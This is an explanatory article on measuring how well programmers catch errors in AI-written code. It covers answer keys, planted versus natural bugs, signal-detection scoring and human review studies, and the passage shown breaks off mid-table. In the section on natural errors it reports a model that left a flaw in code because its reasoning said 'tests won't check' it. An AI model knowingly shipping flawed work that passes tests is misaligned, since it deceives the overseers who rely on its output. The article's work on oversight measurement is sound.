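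OpenAI's study gives some idea of what the filter leaves out. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed its review to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating the answer deserved. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without AI review, only 6% received a rating that poor. The comparison is loose because CriticGPT chose the first group of answers, but it suggests that a fair number of real faults had gone unnoticed.

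Researchers can collect natural errors without waiting for a person to notice them. In a side experiment, McAleese and colleagues had a model attempt hard programming-contest-style problems many times each, then used each problem's tests to find one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which and couldn't run the code. They did worse as the problems got harder, and an AI critic's review didn't significantly help them. Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to testing judgment on natural errors, but the tests alone determine which solution counts as correct.

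### Does passing the tests make code correct?

Tests are a convenient answer key because a computer can apply them. Code that fails a good test is wrong, but code that passes every test may still have faults that nobody wrote a test for or that no test could detect.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, a model proposes a fix and an automatic grader runs the project's tests on it. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR asked four of them, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. Most of these changes had passed the grader. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

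The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. That estimate allows for maintainers being inconsistent or fussy. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

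Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Whoever sets a test has to decide whether poor quality counts as an error, because that determines whether a candidate who objects to clumsy but working code has found a flaw or raised a false alarm. Interviewers who don't settle this will mark the same answer in opposite ways.

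When maintainers reviewed changes that a project had once accepted, they passed only 68% of them. They thought that most of the rejected changes were close, and rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. They also had to work without their usual automatic checks, on problems that were sometimes years old. Even so, if an employer used a single expert's verdicts as the answer key, a candidate's score would depend partly on which expert the employer had asked.

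METR gave each model only one attempt, without the chance to respond to feedback that a human contributor would normally get, so the models might have been able to do better. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share for current models may be quite different.

Some of these disputes are about fact rather than taste. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 project that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 changes that the original tests had wrongly passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts 484 incorrect changes that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks for training models.

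A test-maker could copy how the SWE-Gym researchers decided which changes were incorrect. Models from two families read each change, and a model that labeled it incorrect had to supply a counterexample, a short script in which the change misbehaved. The researchers then ran the script on the original code, the accepted human solution and the change itself. In 172 cases, models from both families labeled the change incorrect but no counterexample held up, and the researchers left these undecided.

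This standard is strict, and it seems right for errors in what code does. The assertion for `has_close_elements` meets it, with [1.0, 1.0] as the counterexample. The standard doesn't help with code quality or with flaws that depend on circumstances, such as the memory use of Ewing's script.

### When the answer key is wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that the tests in these collections were often written to check one particular change to a project, so a different solution that works equally well may fail. METR found little of this in SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for the issue. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid change in only one case.

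A human solution isn't a safe key either. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave three models the description of a function that a C project had added. The function was to return the size of an object, or 0 if its input wasn't an object of the right type. All three models returned 0 in that case, as the description asked. The human programmer's version returned −1. A test-maker who took the human version as correct would mark the models down for following their instructions. (Their code didn't compile, for unrelated reasons.)

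One of the bugs planted in Auckland shows that even a failed test can be an unreliable basis for an answer key. The bug changed `int count = 0;` to `int count;`, which leaves the variable without a starting value. In C, such a variable holds whatever was already in that part of memory. If that happens to be zero, the function works, so a student could run the code and see it pass even though it is wrong.

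A few bad items can distort a test's results, as *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows in a study of AI models reviewing code that describes computer chips. Mahmud started with 120 designs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and used a simulator to confirm which was which. On closer inspection, six of the supposedly faulty versions were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the twelve models' apparent misses. One correct design that all twelve models rejected turned out to have a description that didn't match it.

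When nearly everybody gets an item wrong, the item may be very good or its answer key may be wrong, and an employer can't tell which from the scores alone. If strong candidates fail the same item, the employer should look for a counterexample to the key before drawing conclusions about them.

Answer keys are also incomplete. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents searched real projects for bugs, and only about 7% of their reports matched a bug that the maintainers later fixed, yet the researchers judged about 85% of the reports valid. The rest of a codebase usually has bugs too, so a candidate looking for three planted bugs may well report a fourth that nobody planted. HackerRank's automatic marking would give no credit for it. Asking the candidate for a counterexample would settle most such cases fairly.

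### How planted errors compare with a model's own

The Auckland bugs are mostly changes to a single line, such as a wrong operator or a loop that starts in the wrong place. Models used to make plenty of simple mistakes too. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, of which 83% reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing. Problems such as crashes, slowness or code that is hard to maintain appeared in 59% of the studies, and syntax errors, which stop a program from compiling or running, appeared in 48%. These are shares of studies, not of bugs, so they don't show how common each kind of bug is. Many of the studies also used models that are now several generations old. Reviewers today should seldom see syntax errors, if only because a compiler finds them first.

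When a model changes an existing project, its errors look less like slips. Chong and colleagues had GPT-4o and two smaller models attempt 212 small changes to projects written in C. When the models failed, they sometimes fixed only part of the problem, fixed the wrong thing or deleted unrelated code. In one case, the description said a function should return the element at position `p`, but GPT-4o changed the calculation of `p`, which was already correct.

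The best evidence on recent models comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They recorded the written reasoning of four freely downloadable models, the newest from September 2026, on problems from real projects, and checked the models' claims about the code against the code itself. At least one claim in ten was false. More than half of the confirmed false claims named the right thing but misdescribed what it did. Only 11% referred to the wrong thing or to something missing, such as a function that doesn't exist. The researchers traced two-thirds of 188 failed changes to a false claim of some kind.

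In one of their examples, a model had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. It wrote a method to check the settings, along with a claim that the program would call the method when loading them. But the program only called such methods for the top-level sections of its settings, and the Redis section was further down, so the new method never ran and the program kept accepting invalid settings. A reviewer could study the method closely and still miss the problem, which is in how older code that the model hadn't changed uses the method. Swapping an operator in a working function wouldn't create this kind of error.

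Some errors also survive because the model predicts that nobody will check for them. Wang and colleagues describe a model that added a missing method to JavaScript's arrays in a way that would make the method wrongly appear whenever a program looped over an array's contents. The model's reasoning included the remark that "tests won't check" this. It left the flaw in, and the change passed. The Auckland program discards every bug that the tests don't catch, so it could never present a bug like this one. At work, by contrast, an agent usually runs the tests before it hands over a change, so the errors that reach a reviewer are disproportionately those that the tests missed.

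In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that a model planted on purpose with bugs the same model introduced by accident. They told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to put bugs into existing projects. Separately, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the cases in which it broke an existing test. They then had three models try to fix the bugs.

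| | Planted on request | Made by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added, on average | 12 | 416 |
| Bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 fixed | 55% | 41% |
| Bugs that GPT-5 fixed | 68% | 53% |
| Bugs that GPT-4o fixed | 13% | 19% |

The sizes exaggerate the difference, because the figures for accidental bugs include the whole new feature and not just the mistake in it. But a reviewer has to read the whole feature too. The planted bugs were less varied, and most involved either mistakes in tracking the program's state or changes to data that another part of the program was still using. The two stronger models fixed a smaller share of the accidental bugs than of the planted ones. GPT-4o fixed few of either kind but did slightly better on the accidental ones.

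Sonwane and colleagues measured repair by models, so their results don't show whether natural errors are also harder to notice. Mahmud has the cleanest comparison. The study used three versions of each of 42 chip designs, one correct, one with a planted error (such as a changed operator) and one with a natural error that a model had made. Twelve AI reviewers judged every version, and they missed the planted error in 9 of 504 reviews and the natural error in 28 of 504. Mahmud tentatively suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a model's own error sits in code that the model generated to look right. The reviewers were models and the code described hardware, so this isn't direct evidence about people. But the explanation would apply to people too, and it fits the `has_close_elements` assertion, where the faulty condition looked as if it belonged.

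Many natural errors are easy to find, however. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs that five models had written, and found that almost any test would expose 59% of them. The rest were much harder to expose. The researchers took the hardest faulty program for each task and tried sets of tests that catch as many small, artificial changes to a program as possible. Even these tests revealed only about a third of the hard errors in a program's output. A test-maker who picks natural errors at random will therefore get many that anyone could find by running the code once, so somebody has to choose which errors to use, and that choice affects the test.

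Planted errors vary just as much. OpenAI's contractors were trying to fool a critic, and the bugs they hid were harder for people to find than the natural errors in the same study. Mahmud's planted errors came from mechanical edits and were easier to find than the natural ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) had a model plant faults in OpenStack, a large system for running cloud services, and warns that such faults aren't automatically small, representative or repeatable. A fault that stops a service from starting makes a very different test item from one that lets the service run but quietly corrupts its records.

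The closest match to the job would be a change that an agent made in earnest, that passed the project's tests, and that somebody later proved wrong with a counterexample. The 484 changes from SWE-Gym fit this description, although nobody collected them to test people. To use one in an interview, an employer would have to cut the surrounding project down to what a candidate can read in an hour. That is risky for errors like the one in the Redis settings, because the employer may cut the code that explains the error.

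## How should a mix of correct and flawed code be scored?

The share of flaws a person finds is a useless score if every item in the test is flawed. On ten flawed items, someone who flags everything scores 100% without reading the code. If ten correct items are added, the same person judges only 50% of the items correctly, because the ten new flags are wrong. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) calls testing people on only one kind of item a "surprisingly common mistake" in psychology research.

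A score based only on flaws can also hide a change for the worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. The recommendations came with increasingly detailed accounts of how carefully somebody had checked them. The models caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most detailed one, but the model most affected by the accounts went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

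Percent correct on a mixed set is better, but it still combines how well a person can tell flawed code from correct code with how readily they call code flawed.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates the two. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and it applies whenever somebody has to tell two kinds of thing apart on uncertain evidence. For code review, there are four possible outcomes:

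| | Person flags it | Person accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | Hit | Miss |
| Correct item | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that they flag. Subtracting each from 1 gives the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate.

The theory assumes that every item, correct or flawed, gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Flawed items give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. An odd-looking line that works may raise more doubt than the `has_close_elements` assertion, which looks fine but is wrong. The reader flags any item whose impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the reader has to become better at telling flawed items from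 correct ones.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from flawed items and the average from correct ones. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages. Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell flawed items from correct ones. The value of c is positive if the person leans towards accepting items and negative if they lean towards flagging them.

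The person who flags all twenty items has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items in each rate, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. Both rates are then about 95%, and d′ is exactly zero. The response bias is about −1.7, which is extreme.

Wixted compares two imaginary people on a face-memory test, and the figures apply equally to code. Person A flags 84% of the flawed items and 16% of the correct ones. Person B flags 98% and 50%. If the test had only flawed items, B would score higher, 98% to 84%. On an even mix of flawed and correct items, A scores higher, 84% to 74%. Yet both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ in how readily they flag items, with a c of 0 for A and −1 for B, so B could match A's results by flagging less readily.

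Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that the same theory should guide thinking about human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective oversight in high-risk uses, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. To do that, an overseer must reliably detect the system's errors. Whether an overseer reports an error depends on both sensitivity and response bias, and features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one.

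Langer and colleagues apply this to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, much as a test-maker must decide whether clumsy but working code counts as flawed.

Declining sensitivity and a change in response bias need different remedies. For example, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies developed for it would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

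Measuring d′ and bias separately also helps in judging whether training has worked. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on spotting AI-generated images that showed analysts 50 AI images and only seven real ones. That imbalance could easily have taught them to call everything AI, but their d′ rose by 0.36 while their bias moved only slightly, so they had become better at telling the images apart.

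### The formulas on real figures

In the experiment on assertions by Kaufman and colleagues, participants flagged 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones. The z values are −0.025 and −0.640, which gives:

d′ = −0.025 + 0.640 ≈ 0.6

c = −½ (−0.025 − 0.640) ≈ 0.33

A d′ of 0.6 is low. If people with this sensitivity were shown a correct and an incorrect assertion side by side and asked which was wrong, the theory predicts that they would choose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positive c means that they were biased towards accepting assertions. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught 62% of the incorrect assertions but also flagged 38% of the correct ones. Their percent correct would have barely changed, from 61% to 62%, so it would not have shown the difference in bias.

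These figures pool all the participants and all the functions, which hides a lot. Here are the results for four of the 26 functions, with d′ and c worked out from the published rates:

| Function | Flagged the incorrect assertion | Flagged the correct assertion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 7.7% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 23.1% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
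| `any_int` | 75.0% | 17.6% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Hardly anyone flagged either assertion for `common`, and more than four in five people flagged both for `match_parens`. People couldn't tell the two assertions apart for either function, but they did so well for `any_int`. The overall leaning towards acceptance is therefore an average over items on which people leaned in opposite directions. These functions are extreme cases, which Kaufman and colleagues picked for a follow-up study because the gap between the two assertions was unusually large or small. Only a dozen or so people saw each assertion, so the individual figures are rough.

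Pooling can also distort d′. *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution* (Morey, Pratte and Rouder, 2008) describes a case where people have a true d′ of 2.0 on every item but are much more inclined to say yes on half of them. The pooled data give a d′ of 1.43, no matter how many people take the test. The assertions seem to have differed in this way, so 0.6 may be an underestimate. Morey and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates differences between people and between items at the same time.

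The simpler alternative is to calculate d′ for each person and then average. But each participant saw only about five incorrect assertions, so many people will have a hit rate of 0% or 100%, and the result then depends heavily on how these extreme rates are corrected. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated portrait, and its d′ was 5.50 without the log-linear correction and 3.41 with it. Hautus (1995) found in simulations that this correction was less biased than another common one, though it always made d′ too low (*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*).

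d′ also relies on the assumption that people's impressions of flawed and correct items follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ changes with a person's bias, even though it is supposed to be independent of bias. An examiner can't check this assumption from yes-or-no answers alone, but can by also asking how sure people are, because each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion.

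Showing two versions side by side and having the person choose one avoids bias, so percent correct is a good measure of sensitivity. OpenAI's contractors did this when they had to say which of two solutions had passed the tests. But the method can't detect a habit of accepting everything, and at work engineers usually review one version at a time.

### How often is a flag right?

The share of items that are flawed is called the base rate. Tests often use an even mix, and real work may be very different. Suppose a reviewer with the pooled rates from the assertion experiment checks 1,000 changes:

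| | Half are flawed | 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 245 of 500 | about 25 of 50 |
| Correct changes flagged | about 131 of 500 | about 248 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. Most flags in the second are wrong because it has many more correct changes that can be flagged by mistake. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to clear up, the team spends 62 hours on them, or about two and a half hours for every flaw caught. Of the accepted changes, 3.5% are still flawed, down from 5%.

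The 5% is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when errors are rare, but they may change.

A test with a realistic base rate has its own problems. If 5% of items are flawed, someone who accepts everything is right 95% of the time, while the reviewer in the table is right 73% of the time, so scoring by percent correct would rank the person who does no reviewing above the one who does. A test of 20 items would also contain only one flaw, so the hit rate could only be 0% or 100%. An even mix of correct and flawed items measures sensitivity much more efficiently, as long as the employer recalculates the results for the real base rate before drawing conclusions about the job.

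Whether a flag that is right 9% of the time is worth raising depends on what the mistakes cost. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should flag a change whenever

(chance that it is flawed) × (cost of a miss) > (chance that it is correct) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being flawed, or just under 5%. This may be sensible for software that moves money, but the same reviewer would be a nuisance on a prototype that the team will throw away next week. No single value of c is right for every employer, so it makes little sense to add c to a candidate's total as if it were another skill.

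### How little a short test can show

Suppose a candidate judges seven of ten items correctly. Their true rate is the share they would get right over a very large number of similar items. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a result, runs from about 40% to 89% at the usual 95% confidence level. This candidate could be excellent or no more accurate than a coin flip. About one in six people who guess on every item will get seven or more right.

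The same goes for d′. Suppose someone judges five flawed and five correct items and has three hits and one false alarm. Their d′, with the log-linear correction, is 0.9. One more hit would raise it to 1.3. That increase is more than half the d′ of the whole group in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

More items narrow the range, but slowly. Getting 28 right out of 40 still leaves it between 55% and 82%. At the pace of the assertion experiment, 40 items would take three or four hours, probably over several sessions. Ten items per person were enough for Kaufman and colleagues, who were comparing averages over hundreds of judgments, but an employer has to decide about one person.

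Interviews with three bugs measure ability much less precisely. Pérez found one of three and was turned down, but that result is consistent with his finding anywhere from about 6% to 79% of such bugs in the long run. A candidate who finds all three could have a true rate anywhere from 44% upwards. A candidate who finds 60% of such bugs in the long run will find all three about one time in five, and one or none about one time in three.

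Even those ranges are too narrow for Pérez, because they assume that each bug is a separate chance to succeed. His three bugs were all in the same file, so a single decision about where to look affected all of them, and the interview had closer to one item than three. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that questions about the same material break this assumption and are better treated as one unit.

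Peh and colleagues also draw on a long-standing finding that, in tests that imitate real tasks, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. A test with three bugs in three small, unrelated programs would therefore measure a candidate's skill better than one with three bugs in a single large program, as long as getting to know each program doesn't use up the hour.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much a longer test would help. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and a test of reliability ρ that becomes k times as long with similar items has a reliability of

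kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a three-bug interview had a reliability of 0.4, an employer who wanted 0.8 would need six times as many bugs (k = 6), or eighteen. The 0.4 is a guess, because no employer that describes such interviews has published a figure.

Even in a longer bug hunt, interviewers can count a candidate's wrong flags but can't calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody has defined the correct items. One solution is to treat every function as an item. If three of a codebase's 60 functions are flawed, the base rate is 5%, and a candidate who flags only 5% of the correct functions will raise about three false alarms, as many as there are bugs. An interviewer who saw only the three wrong flags might not realize that this candidate is a careful reviewer.

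A short test can still be useful as a coarse screen, especially for identifying people who find no errors across several easy items, but it can't justify ranking a score of seven above a score of six.

### Credit for locating, explaining and repairing

An ordinary hit rate gives full credit to someone who flags a flawed item for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation violated. Their models did so in 98% of their hits. For code, the reviewer could point to the faulty line or give an input on which the code fails.

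It is better to calculate d′ from the plain judgments and report next to it the share of hits that had the right reason. Counting only right-reason hits in d′ would make the comparison lopsided, because a flag on a flawed item would need a good reason to count, while any flag on a correct item would count as a false alarm. Someone who flagged everything for poor reasons would have a hit rate near zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Their d′ would be strongly negative, as if they could tell the items apart perfectly but had swapped the two responses.

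*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which it treats as a signal detection task, and intervention. Repairing code belongs to intervention, so d′ has nothing to say about it and it needs a score of its own. Peh and colleagues mark each item in ordered bands, where a candidate must meet all the requirements of a band to get into it. For a flawed piece of code, the bands could be:

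1. The candidate flags the item.
2. The candidate also locates the fault.
3. The candidate also gives a case in which the code fails.
4. The candidate also repairs the code without breaking anything that worked.

Under this scheme, someone who rewrites the line without noticing the fault stays in the first band, even if the new line is correct. That seems right for a test of reading code. An employer who mainly wants working software might prefer to score the repair separately.

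The band scores for flawed items shouldn't be added to the scores for correct items. A correct item has no fault to locate, so accepting it can earn only one point, while a flawed item can earn up to four. A candidate who expected to earn all four points on any real flaw would score highest by flagging every item with more than a one in five chance of being wrong. A combined total would therefore encourage the suspicion that the correct items are meant to detect.

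### Scoring confidence

A reviewer who is wrong but sure won't ask a colleague or run another test, as an unsure reviewer can, so it is worth measuring whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. The simplest way is to ask for the probability that each item is flawed and score the answers with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe.

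The best-known example is the Brier score, which the portrait study used. It is the squared difference between the stated probability that an item is flawed and the truth, which is 1 for a flawed item and 0 for a correct one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate believes that an item has a 70% chance of being flawed. If they say 70%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if the item is flawed and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any answer other than what they believe has a higher expected penalty, such as 0.25 for saying 50% or 0.30 for saying 100%.

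If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, the honest answer gets an average penalty of 0.42 and an answer of 100% gets 0.30, so the candidate does better by exaggerating. Many home-made schemes, such as bonus points for being sure and right, also reward exaggeration.

Participants in the assertion experiment rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. A 4 can be read loosely as 80%, though the scale doesn't measure probability. Someone who reports 80% confidence in every judgment and is right 61% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.27. Answering 50% every time would give a better score of 0.25.

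The Brier score reflects both what candidates know and how honestly they report the limits of their knowledge, so an examiner should read it alongside d′. It also works less well when the score decides who gets a job. Candidates who think they are below the pass mark have a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities, since a slightly better expected score would still leave them failing.

### Serious and trivial errors

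Missing a bug that deletes customers' records is worse than missing a misspelled error message. Tests usually reflect this by giving serious bugs more points, but a candidate can make up for missing a serious bug by finding trivial ones. If one serious bug is worth five points and ten trivial ones are worth one each, a candidate who finds everything except the serious bug still gets 10 out of 15.

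Medical examiners have faced the same problem. Peh and colleagues describe data from one medical school in which many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to a patient's safety. Some licensing exams now fail candidates for certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. Peh and colleagues take a similar approach to tests of AI use, capping the score after a serious failure instead of deducting points.

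The drawback of a ceiling is that scores depend heavily on very few items. A candidate who catches 80% of serious bugs still has a 20% chance of missing any particular one, and a mistake in the answer key for that item would penalise everyone who read the code correctly. An employer could include two serious bugs in separate programs and apply the ceiling only to candidates who miss both. If the misses are independent, the ceiling applies to 4% of candidates who catch 80% of such bugs and 25% of those who catch only half. This is fairer to good candidates, but three-quarters of the weaker group avoid the ceiling.

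## How well do programmers tell correct AI output from flawed output?

Programmers miss a large share of the errors in AI-generated code. In five experiments where the researchers knew which code was flawed, participants caught between roughly 14% and 70% of the flaws. The range is wide partly because the tasks differed. Some participants judged a single line of code, while others were building something and hadn't been told that the AI's code might be flawed.

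### Judging one assertion at a time

Kaufman and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They set out to test whether a plain-English comment helps people judge an assertion, but the gap between correct and incorrect assertions was so large that it became their main result.

The study received 106 survey submissions and kept the 86 from people who met its criteria, which included passing three attention checks. Two-thirds of them were professional developers. Their average age was 27, and most had between one and ten years of programming experience.

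Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and flagged 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their odds of judging an assertion correctly were nearly three times as high when the assertion was correct as when it was incorrect.

These reviewers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking how sure they were would not have helped a manager decide which verdicts to recheck.

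Experience didn't seem to help either. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that years of programming, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. There could still be a modest effect, because ten items give a very noisy score for each person and few participants were beginners or veterans.

Comments made no overall difference to accuracy. Each item came with one of four kinds of comment or with none. An exact comment described the assertion faithfully. An over-specified one described a stricter condition than the assertion checked, an under-specified one left out part of the condition, and an incorrect one did both. Even exact comments didn't reliably help, and they slowed people down, from about 94 seconds on an item without a comment to about 115 seconds on one with an exact comment.

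Under-specified comments may have made people less accurate. People who saw them were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% of the time for those who saw no comment, and did significantly worse than those who saw exact comments. This result is tentative (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). There is firmer evidence that people were more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

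In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), Li, Treude and Turel gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions, some with AI-written comments and some without. Programmers who saw the comments submitted code closer to the AI's, whatever their level of expertise. Comments seem to make programmers more willing to accept AI output without helping them judge it.

Kaufman and colleagues used only assertions about code, not whole programs, and the assertions were written by older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers expect people to do worse on longer code. That is plausible, but reviewers can also run a whole program to check it.

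### What people did when they missed an error

The incorrect assertion that people missed most often was for `common`, a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With `result` again standing for whatever the function returned, it reads:

```
assert result == sorted([
    value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and result.count(value) == 1
])
```

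The assertion builds its own list of shared elements and compares it with the function's answer. Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is also in the second list and appears once in the result. It therefore compares [1] with [1, 1] and fails.

The last condition seems to remove repeated values, but it counts how often a value appears in the result, and a correct function's result has no repeats. The condition is therefore true for every shared value and removes nothing. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion flagged it. Trying the two examples in the function's description wouldn't have revealed the error, because neither has a repeated number in the first list.

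Participants did much better on the incorrect assertion for `any_int`, which 75% flagged. It simply left out a requirement, that the inputs be integers.

The think-aloud study helps explain the difference. Ten programmers judged five items each, and in 31 of the 50 judgments the programmer read the description or comment first and then checked the code against it. Many compared the two clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing, as in `any_int`, but badly when the clause is there and does something other than what it appears to do, as in `common` and `has_close_elements`.

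A counterexample would have exposed these errors, but people mostly looked for one after they had become suspicious. They judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times and worked through a failing example in 18 of those cases. In 14 of the 18, the example confirmed a judgment they had already reached another way. People who thought an assertion was correct only occasionally looked for a counterexample.

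Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgments, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not explain the whole difference, since people probably rely on it more when an item is hard.

Overall, the ten programmers were right 78% of the time, compared with about 56% expected from the survey results for the same items. Several differences could explain the gap. The ten were not the people surveyed, nearly all had more than five years of experience, and every item came with an exact comment. They also had to explain their reasoning to a researcher, which makes it harder to skim the code. If that helped, an interview in which candidates talk through their review may overstate how well they review alone.

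### Professionals and security flaws

Two experiments tested whether working developers would notice insecure code that an assistant gave them. The participants' task was to build software, and reviewing the assistant's code was only part of it.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini asked 76 freelance developers to store users' passwords. Three of the four groups had a ChatGPT-like assistant that suggested using MD5, which turns a password into a scrambled value that a website can store in its place. MD5 is unsafe for passwords because it is so quick to compute that anyone who steals the stored values can try enormous numbers of guesses.

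The researchers also tried prompts about security, warnings about insecure suggestions, and official guidelines on storing passwords. These made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those told about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution, believing it was secure and often saying they were confident.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers had one to five years of experience. Most chose one of three tasks: adding a feature, starting a project or debugging a file upload. The instructions didn't mention security, and neither did any of the 14 in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in the same session.

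Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One, who was adding a feature that let users update their profiles, noticed that the model's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included the risk of attacks that overload a service, which he said he hadn't thought of. Asking a good question like this is a useful skill, but a different one from spotting the flaw in the code.

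The two engineers who succeeded had entered the profession at different times relative to the arrival of AI tools, and every such group included engineers who missed flaws. With only two successes and a narrow range of experience, the study couldn't have detected much of a pattern.

A rate of two in 14 is also weak evidence of what these engineers could have found if asked to look. One said he was satisfied with the output for the research task but wouldn't have been in his real job. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) observed 21 people storing passwords with AI help and found that they put convenience before security unless the instructions explicitly asked for secure storage.

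### An agent whose code passes the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants ranged from beginner to advanced Python programmers, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each built six small features with the agent. The agent's first version was correct for two features and visibly failed the automatic checks for another two. For the other two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

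Participants had to pass the checks before handing over a feature. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that every requirement was met.

In one task, the agent had to work out a club member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The planted defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

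Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in every case, so the 43 failures can be divided up by where the checking went wrong:

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
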